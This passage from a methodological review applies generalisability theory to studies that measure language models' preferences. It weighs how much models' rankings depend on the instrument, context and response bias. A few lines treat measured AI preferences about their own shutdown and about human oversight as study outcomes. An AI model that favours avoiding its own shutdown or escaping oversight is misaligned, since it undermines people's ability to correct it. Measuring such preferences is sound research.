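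A model's whole ordering can also have a high coefficient even when little of that ordering is specific to the model. Of the 0.2162 that counts as signal, 0.1883 comes from the ordering shared by all the models. Averaging the other models' scores could therefore predict much of GPT's ordering without any data from GPT.

In Anand's benchmarking study, the ceiling for a single judge on MT-Bench depended on the object of measurement. The study tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The ceiling was 0.600 when the object was a configured system. When the object was the model, differences between configurations no longer counted as signal, and the same judgments gave a ceiling of 0.404.

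Some claims, such as "GPT would accept a month of shutdown to earn a point", are about the level of a preference rather than its place in an ordering. For these claims, Brennan uses a dependability coefficient, which also counts an instrument's general tendency to give high or low scores as error. Nobody can calculate this coefficient from Hung's components, because standardising removed the levels. Claims about one outcome, such as human oversight, need the separate analysis described earlier.

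### Whether the instruments are a sample

The decision study treats the five instruments as a random sample from a universe of instruments, and the next 33 as further draws from it. Brennan says this assumption is seldom literally true but is a useful idealisation in most circumstances. It works best when people broadly agree on what belongs in the universe, as they might for arithmetic problems suitable for ten-year-olds. There is no such agreement about ways of asking a language model what it prefers. The universe could include every paraphrase of a forced choice, questions put to a model playing a character, or tasks in which the model acts instead of answering.

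The required number of instruments depends heavily on which instruments the universe contains. Forced choice and self-prediction are near-duplicates, and we assume, as before, that they agree perfectly about how the models differ. If all instruments in the universe were this similar, two would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80. This pair would account for most of the estimated preference signal, so the other nine pairs would share a variance of only about 0.006 on average. In a universe where instruments agreed no better than those nine pairs, reaching 0.80 would take nearly 190 instruments (both calculated here).

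Anand directly showed the effect of changing the universe of judges. The full panel of nine contained a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a copy of another judge that ran through a different provider. MT-Bench needed 25 judges to reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 items when the universe included all nine, but five when it included only the six current models. Anand argues that a reliability figure is undetermined unless the universe is stated, and the same applies to Hung's 38 instruments.

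The copied judge also shows why near-duplicates add little. Its disagreement with the original was at most 5 per cent of the disagreement between different current models, so averaging the two would have removed almost none of the error from the choice of judge. Reaching 38 instruments by writing 33 variants of the points game would have the same problem. The variants would mostly repeat the same errors, but the formula would count each one as adding as much new information as an average instrument among Hung's five.

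A better projection would treat instruments as nested within families. One part of the error would then fall as the number of families grows, and another as the number of instruments grows. Brennan gives the formulas for such designs, but Hung's data contain only two pairs of similar instruments and the exchange-rate question on its own, which is too little to estimate the two parts well. Hung calls the gap between the 38 instruments and the four families that researchers have built so far close to an order of magnitude, but this compares a number of instruments with a number of families. If most of the disagreement lies between families, a researcher would need many more families, and extra instruments within the existing ones would hardly help.

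The interval also probably understates the uncertainty about a new instrument. Its 224 degrees of freedom treat the three-way effects as separate draws, but these effects come from only five instruments, and instruments in the same family probably share some of them. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* raises a related doubt about Cronbach's alpha. Alpha estimates the generalisability coefficient, but it isn't clear how large the errors from sampling items can be, or how they depend on whether the items all measure the same thing.

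### Treating the instruments as fixed

A researcher who doubts that the instruments represent any universe can treat them as fixed. The three-way component, divided by the number of instruments, then counts as signal, and only replicate noise remains as error:

(0.0279 + 0.1963/5) / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.84.

The same step raises the coefficient in the California example from 0.70 to 0.93, if the five science tasks are the only ones of interest. As Brennan points out, fixing the instruments makes the inference safer, but limits it to those instruments. The coefficient of 0.84 means that another run with the same five instruments would largely reproduce the differences between the models' average profiles.

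For a single fixed instrument with five replicates, the coefficient is 0.77, and six replicates would bring it above 0.80 (calculated here, for an average instrument). The company with a single interview script, mentioned at the start, could therefore measure differences between its models' responses to that script with only a few replicates.

Gelman finds five incompatible definitions of fixed and random effects in the statistical literature and prefers to distinguish finite-population variance from superpopulation variance. The first describes the levels a study included, and the second describes the larger group from which new levels would come. Both can have the same point estimate, but the superpopulation variance is more uncertain. With only two levels and plenty of data, for example, an analyst knows the difference between those two levels almost exactly but still knows very little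 about a third.

In Gelman's example, a study compares five medical treatments that researchers believe are the only ones, and someone later discovers that they belong to a larger family. The estimates for the five treatments and both variances stay the same, but the superpopulation variance becomes useful because it describes the treatments nobody has tried.

In Hung's data, the coefficient for these five instruments is 0.84, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.77 to 0.89 by the same F method. The coefficient for instruments in general is 0.35 and much more uncertain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.58. More replicates would narrow the first interval towards 1, but a clearly better estimate for instruments in general would require new instruments, preferably from new families, and more models.

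## What other studies find when the way of asking changes

Hung's instruments mostly give conflicting results about how language models differ. Other researchers have asked the same model in two ways and found correlations above 0.9, while others have changed only the setting of a question and found that preferences changed. Differences in how similar the questions were and in what each group correlated explain much of this conflict.

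### Similar questions and dissimilar ones

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides the clearest evidence that different ways of asking give similar results. Five frontier models from two companies chose between 72 entities to which a person might donate, judging each of the 2,556 possible pairs five times. The study converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer, and this ranking correlated with the Elo ranking at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model. The models could also rank the entities alphabetically almost without error, and that order was unrelated to their preferences, so the agreement doesn't come from arbitrary lists.

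Both methods involve asking the model which entity it prefers. Slama and colleagues also compared the Elo ranking with answers and behaviour less directly related to that question.

| Compared with the model's preference ranking | Correlations in the five models |
|---|---|
| Advice to a user choosing between two entities | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Direct ranking of 36 entities | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
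| Willingness to give donation advice at all | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for an entity | −0.24 to 0.64 |

Agreement is high for the model's stated choices about which entity deserves more, and weaker for refusals and accuracy. Even the 0.64 in the last row reflects a small effect. Slama and colleagues put the accuracy differences at under 1 percentage point, but thousands of questions per entity are enough for a difference that small to show up in a ranking. They found no evidence that preferences affected performance on longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

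Mazeika and colleagues changed their question less. They repeated their forced choices with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with altered punctuation and typing errors, with reworded questions, and with different option labels. They also placed the question after long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly in every comparison, and far more than randomly generated utilities did. Random utilities are a weak baseline, though, and because every version was still a forced choice scored in the same way, these checks are closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to validity.

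Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, compared formats that differ more. They adapted a survey that economists had used to value cleaner rivers, and asked six models to advise a household. In the referendum format, the model recommends voting yes or no on a policy that would cost the household a stated amount in tax, from $20 to $3,000 a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended yes in all 600 answers of the first round, even at $3,000 for a household earning $75,000. In the open-ended format, the model names the highest tax worth paying, and Haiku's median answers were between $575 and $1,650. GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87 per cent of the time at $3,000, but its open-ended answers ranged from $400 to $1,200.

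The household in the open-ended question had a higher income, $100,000, which should have raised the answers, so the difference in income can't explain the gap. A tendency to answer yes might explain it. The prompt always listed "No" first, and Alexander and Kling have not yet tried the reverse order. Only the four older models answered the open-ended question. The two newest, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, recommended yes less often as the tax rose, as a sensible adviser would, so their answers in the two formats might agree better.

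Wording also mattered within the open-ended format. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

Similarity between questions therefore explains only part of the conflict. Slama and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.80 even though dividing $100,000 is a different kind of answer from picking A or B. Preferences can also differ when the kind of answer stays the same.

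### How far apart the outcomes lie

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the forced choice and changed the task around it. Five models chose between pairs of 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or with no such task. Each model made 122,500 choices, and the researchers fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context. Rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

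Both figures describe the same data. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 still allows a typical shift of about four places (calculated here as a root mean square). The outcomes range from nuclear war to saving 100 bees, and no writing task will move nuclear war near the top, so the overall correlation stays high even when outcomes in the middle of the list change places. The 60.8 per cent also needs careful interpretation, because each outcome could differ between any of ten pairs of contexts. When every pair is counted separately, 21.9 per cent of the comparisons were significant.

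The correlations are often lower among outcomes of the same kind, which lie closer together. They average 0.88 for outcomes about human life and 0.92 for those about animals. This can happen even if context has no larger effect on these outcomes. Suppose 96 per cent of the variance in a ranking is stable and 4 per cent changes with the context. If the outcomes lay half as far apart, the stable variance would fall from 96 to 24 and the changing variance would still be 4, so the correlation would be 24/28 = 0.86 (calculated here).

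A high correlation thus depends partly on which outcomes the researchers picked. Hung's 15 outcomes all concern what happens to the model itself, so they leave out the catastrophes and windfalls that rank at the extremes of a longer list. In the closest category in Trhlik and colleagues' data, which includes outcomes such as preventing the model's own shutdown, three of the five models ranked the outcomes in exactly the same order in every context. But for Mistral Small 4, the correlations between contexts averaged 0.76 and fell to 0.40 for the two contexts that differed most.

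Exchange rates changed more than rankings did. To calculate these rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate among the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Rates in any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. In extreme cases, the rate changed more than twentyfold, and some of these cases probably occurred because ratios become erratic when the denominator is close to zero. The rate between money and human life is less affected by this problem, but it still varied by a factor of 1.89.

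These shifts are consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' checks, which reworded the question or put unrelated text in front of it. Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of a piece of writing for a particular audience. They ran a second experiment on how models rank 15 countries for qualities such as "better vibes" and life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, paraphrasing in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. The temperature result is about what chance alone would produce.

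Some effects of context were common to all five models, which moved towards countries of the Global South when writing a video-blog script and towards the Global North when they had no writing task. A shared shift like this belongs to the instrument-by-outcome component and doesn't change the differences between models. Other shifts were specific to a model. Context made a significant difference in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but in only 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. Hung kept the context constant, so the 0.876 includes neither kind of shift.

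### Agreement within a model and differences between models

The correlations reported by Slama, Mazeika and Trhlik compare a model with itself, whereas Hung's instrument dependence describes differences between models. The variance components show how the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

Without replicate noise, the expected correlation between one model's scores on two instruments is

(V(*o*) + V(*mo*)) / (V(*o*) + V(*mo*) + V(*io*) + V(*mio*)).

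If the second set of scores comes from a different model, V(*mo*) drops out of the numerator, but V(*o*), the ordering that all models share, remains. The table uses Hung's estimates and changes only the parts that the models share (calculated here).

| Case | V(*o*) | V(*io*) | Same model, two instruments | Different models, two instruments | Instrument dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hung's estimates | 0.188 | 0.312 | 0.298 | 0.260 | 0.876 |
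| Outcomes further apart | 5.82 | 0.312 | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.876 |
| Outcomes further apart, no shared shifts | 2.23 | 0 | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.876 |

In the middle row, the outcomes are 5.6 times as far apart as Hung's. The correlation within each model is 0.92, as in Slama and colleagues' study, but the correlation between models is almost as high, and the differences between models depend on the instrument exactly as much as before. A correlation of 0.92 within each model can therefore occur even when the model-specific signal is very weak.

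It is also compatible with a strong one. One could distinguish the two cases with Slama and colleagues' data by correlating model A's Elo ranking with model B's direct ranking. If that correlation were also about 0.9, the agreement would come from an ordering that the models share. If it were much lower, the models would have distinct preferences that persist when the method changes, and Hung's result would not extend to that kind of question.

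Distinguishing between the objects of measurement doesn't remove the difference between 0.298 and 0.92 within a single model. More similar questions and more widely separated outcomes could both contribute. The published figures don't show how much each contributes, because no group has varied the two separately.

There is good evidence that models share much of their ordering. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies choose between two questions or two pieces of work and then start on the one they chose. Across ten types of question, the median correlation between two models was about 0.79. Nearly every model's favorite questions were those the researchers had reconstructed from what models write when free to write anything. All 20 avoided product recommendations and ethical judgments. Across nine sectors of paid work, the correlations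 were lower, at about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models had correlations close to zero or slightly negative.

The figure for questions is close to the average of 0.77 among the five models in Hung's main analysis. Both studies found a large shared ordering, so Wang and colleagues' result is not evidence against Hung's. Researchers would need a second instrument to find out whether the remaining differences between the 20 models persist when the models are asked in another way.

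Wang and colleagues estimated how much models favour particular features of a question, such as whether an honest answer would be unwelcome. In one check, they scored the same choices twice, once using each model's own labels for those features and once using the labels that most models agreed on. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.64, which suggests caution.

Models may also be growing more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping training data is the reason. As explained earlier, greater similarity between models raises instrument dependence even if the instruments stay the same.

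### When a model may decline to choose

Most of these studies require the model to pick a side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without that requirement, testing 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. It measured stated preferences by asking which of two values matters more in the abstract, and revealed preferences by having models choose in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. In some versions the model had to pick a side, and in others it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends.

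When both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the correlation between stated and revealed rankings varied widely from model to model. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains both movements fairly well. Models answered 48 to 100 per cent of the abstract questions neutrally, so the remaining comparisons were those where a model had a clear preference. Dropping the close comparisons has much the same effect as picking outcomes that lie far apart. Once models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, some made hardly any decisive choices from which to rank 16 values. The low correlations therefore reflect a lack of information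 more than opposed preferences.

The evidence from any single model is weak. With 16 values, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.2 runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, and the interval around 0.7 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9 (calculated here). The increase is more convincing because it appeared across many models.

A model can also give consistent rankings when forced to choose, even if it often gives no valid answer otherwise. To get valid answers, Slama and colleagues started each response with a statement of compliance, or told the model to do so, and tried up to 100 times. When they repeated the pairwise donation questions without that opening, one of the five models gave no valid answer in 100 attempts on 37 per cent of the questions. Its preference and direct rankings agree as closely as those of the other models, but they describe its answers under pressure to choose.

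In Hung's study, an answer of zero to the exchange-rate question may have meant that the model declined to set a price. If so, answering was optional on this instrument and forced on the others, which would explain some of its disagreement with them. This difference can't explain most of the instrument dependence, which stayed high when Hung left out the exchange-rate question.

### Habits that look like preferences

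A model can also answer consistently for reasons unrelated to the question's content. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality and risk-taking tests designed for people. They looked for response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content.

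Personality tests contain items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a person's neuroticism score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Let θ be the trait, *b* the bias and *c* the midpoint of the scale. The average answers to the two kinds of item are then

forward items: θ + *b*  
reverse items: 2*c* − θ + *b*.

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, and the bias moves them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A positive correlation across respondents then means the bias varies more than the trait.

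The correlations for the five personality traits ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 among about 21,000 people and from 0.61 to 0.81 among the 56 models. The bias's share of the variance is (1 + correlation)/2, which is 9 to 16 per cent for people and 81 to 90 per cent for models. More capable models had less bias, though still more than people.

Such a bias can make a test look reliable. Across 29 tests and tasks, the items correlated strongly when they all pointed the same way, and hardly at all when half were reversed. Five of the models answered every personality item with the same number, so their answers were perfectly consistent but gave no information about personality.

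This problem has little effect on the pairwise studies, because Slama, Mazeika and Trhlik all presented pairs in both orders, and Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the bias separately. Wang and colleagues' precautions were warranted because six of their 20 models (counted here from the sample sizes) favoured one position so strongly that they would choose it at least 76 per cent of the time when the options were otherwise evenly matched.

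In Hung's data, standardising removes a uniform habit of this kind, but not a habit of always taking the points on the ramps, where favourable outcomes work like reverse items. An adapted version of Meyer and colleagues' test could detect that habit. The analyst would average the unreversed switch points separately for favourable and unfavourable outcomes, then correlate the two averages across models. A clearly positive correlation would suggest that the models differ more in how readily they take the points than in their preferences among the outcomes. With eight models the result would be rough, but the test needs no new data.

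### Variance shares in other measurements

Several groups have now split the variance in other things that language models produce. The largest source differs from study to study.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Largest source | What the share is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung | Models' preferences | Replicate noise, 31.1% | Single standardised scores |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Content of company earnings calls | Differences between calls, 34.4% | Single scores, not standardised by model |
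| Messing, safety benchmark | Safety of models' answers | Choice of judge, 43.8% | The error variance of the overall average |
| Messing, MMLU | Knowledge, by multiple choice | Test questions, 72.2% | The error variance of the overall average |
| Meyer and colleagues | Models' personality traits | Response bias, 81–90% | Trait and bias variance between models |

The larger share for judges in safety testing (43.8) than for instruments in preference testing (29.7 or 18.6) does not show that judges matter more. Messing's shares refer to an average over many answers, and averaging reduces each source of variance by a different amount. Judges have the largest share in the table because the safety study had only three of them, compared with 141 items. If Messing divided each component by those numbers, the variance between items in a single rating is about 22 times the variance between judges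 (calculated here).

After the same conversion, noise is no longer the largest source of variance in Hung's results. In a model's profile averaged over five instruments and five replicates, the shared ordering of outcomes accounts for 57 per cent of the variance and noise for only 4 per cent (calculated here).

Standardising the scores also changes the shares of variance. Boustanifar and Mansouri did not remove the tendency of some models to score every text higher than others do, which made up 33.4 per cent of the variance. Removing it, as Hung's method would, would raise the share for differences between calls from 34.4 to 34.4/66.6 = 52 per cent (calculated here), even though the texts and the models' ability to tell them apart would be the same.

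Language models also have different roles in these studies. Hung counts consistent differences between models as signal, whereas Boustanifar and Mansouri use models as instruments for reading a text and count any difference between them as error. An audit of brand recommendations such as *The Dice Roll Method* studies the brands, and which differences count as error depends on what the auditor wants to know about them.

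Studies also differ in what they mean by "prompt". Changes in wording contributed less than 0.5 per cent in Messing's safety study and 2.7 per cent on MMLU. These small figures need not contradict Hung's results, because Messing required every version of a prompt to keep the same task, answer format and scoring method, which all differ between Hung's instruments. Messing's figures agree better with Mazeika and colleagues' checks, in which rewording also made little difference.

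Even within one design, the shares depend on what the researchers ask about. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, differences between calls accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in scores for sentiment and 13 per cent for integrity. The share was 4 per cent when the models had to count specific expressions, such as names and dates, and divide the count by the length of the text. The researchers had expected the models to agree most on that task, because its rule was the most explicit.
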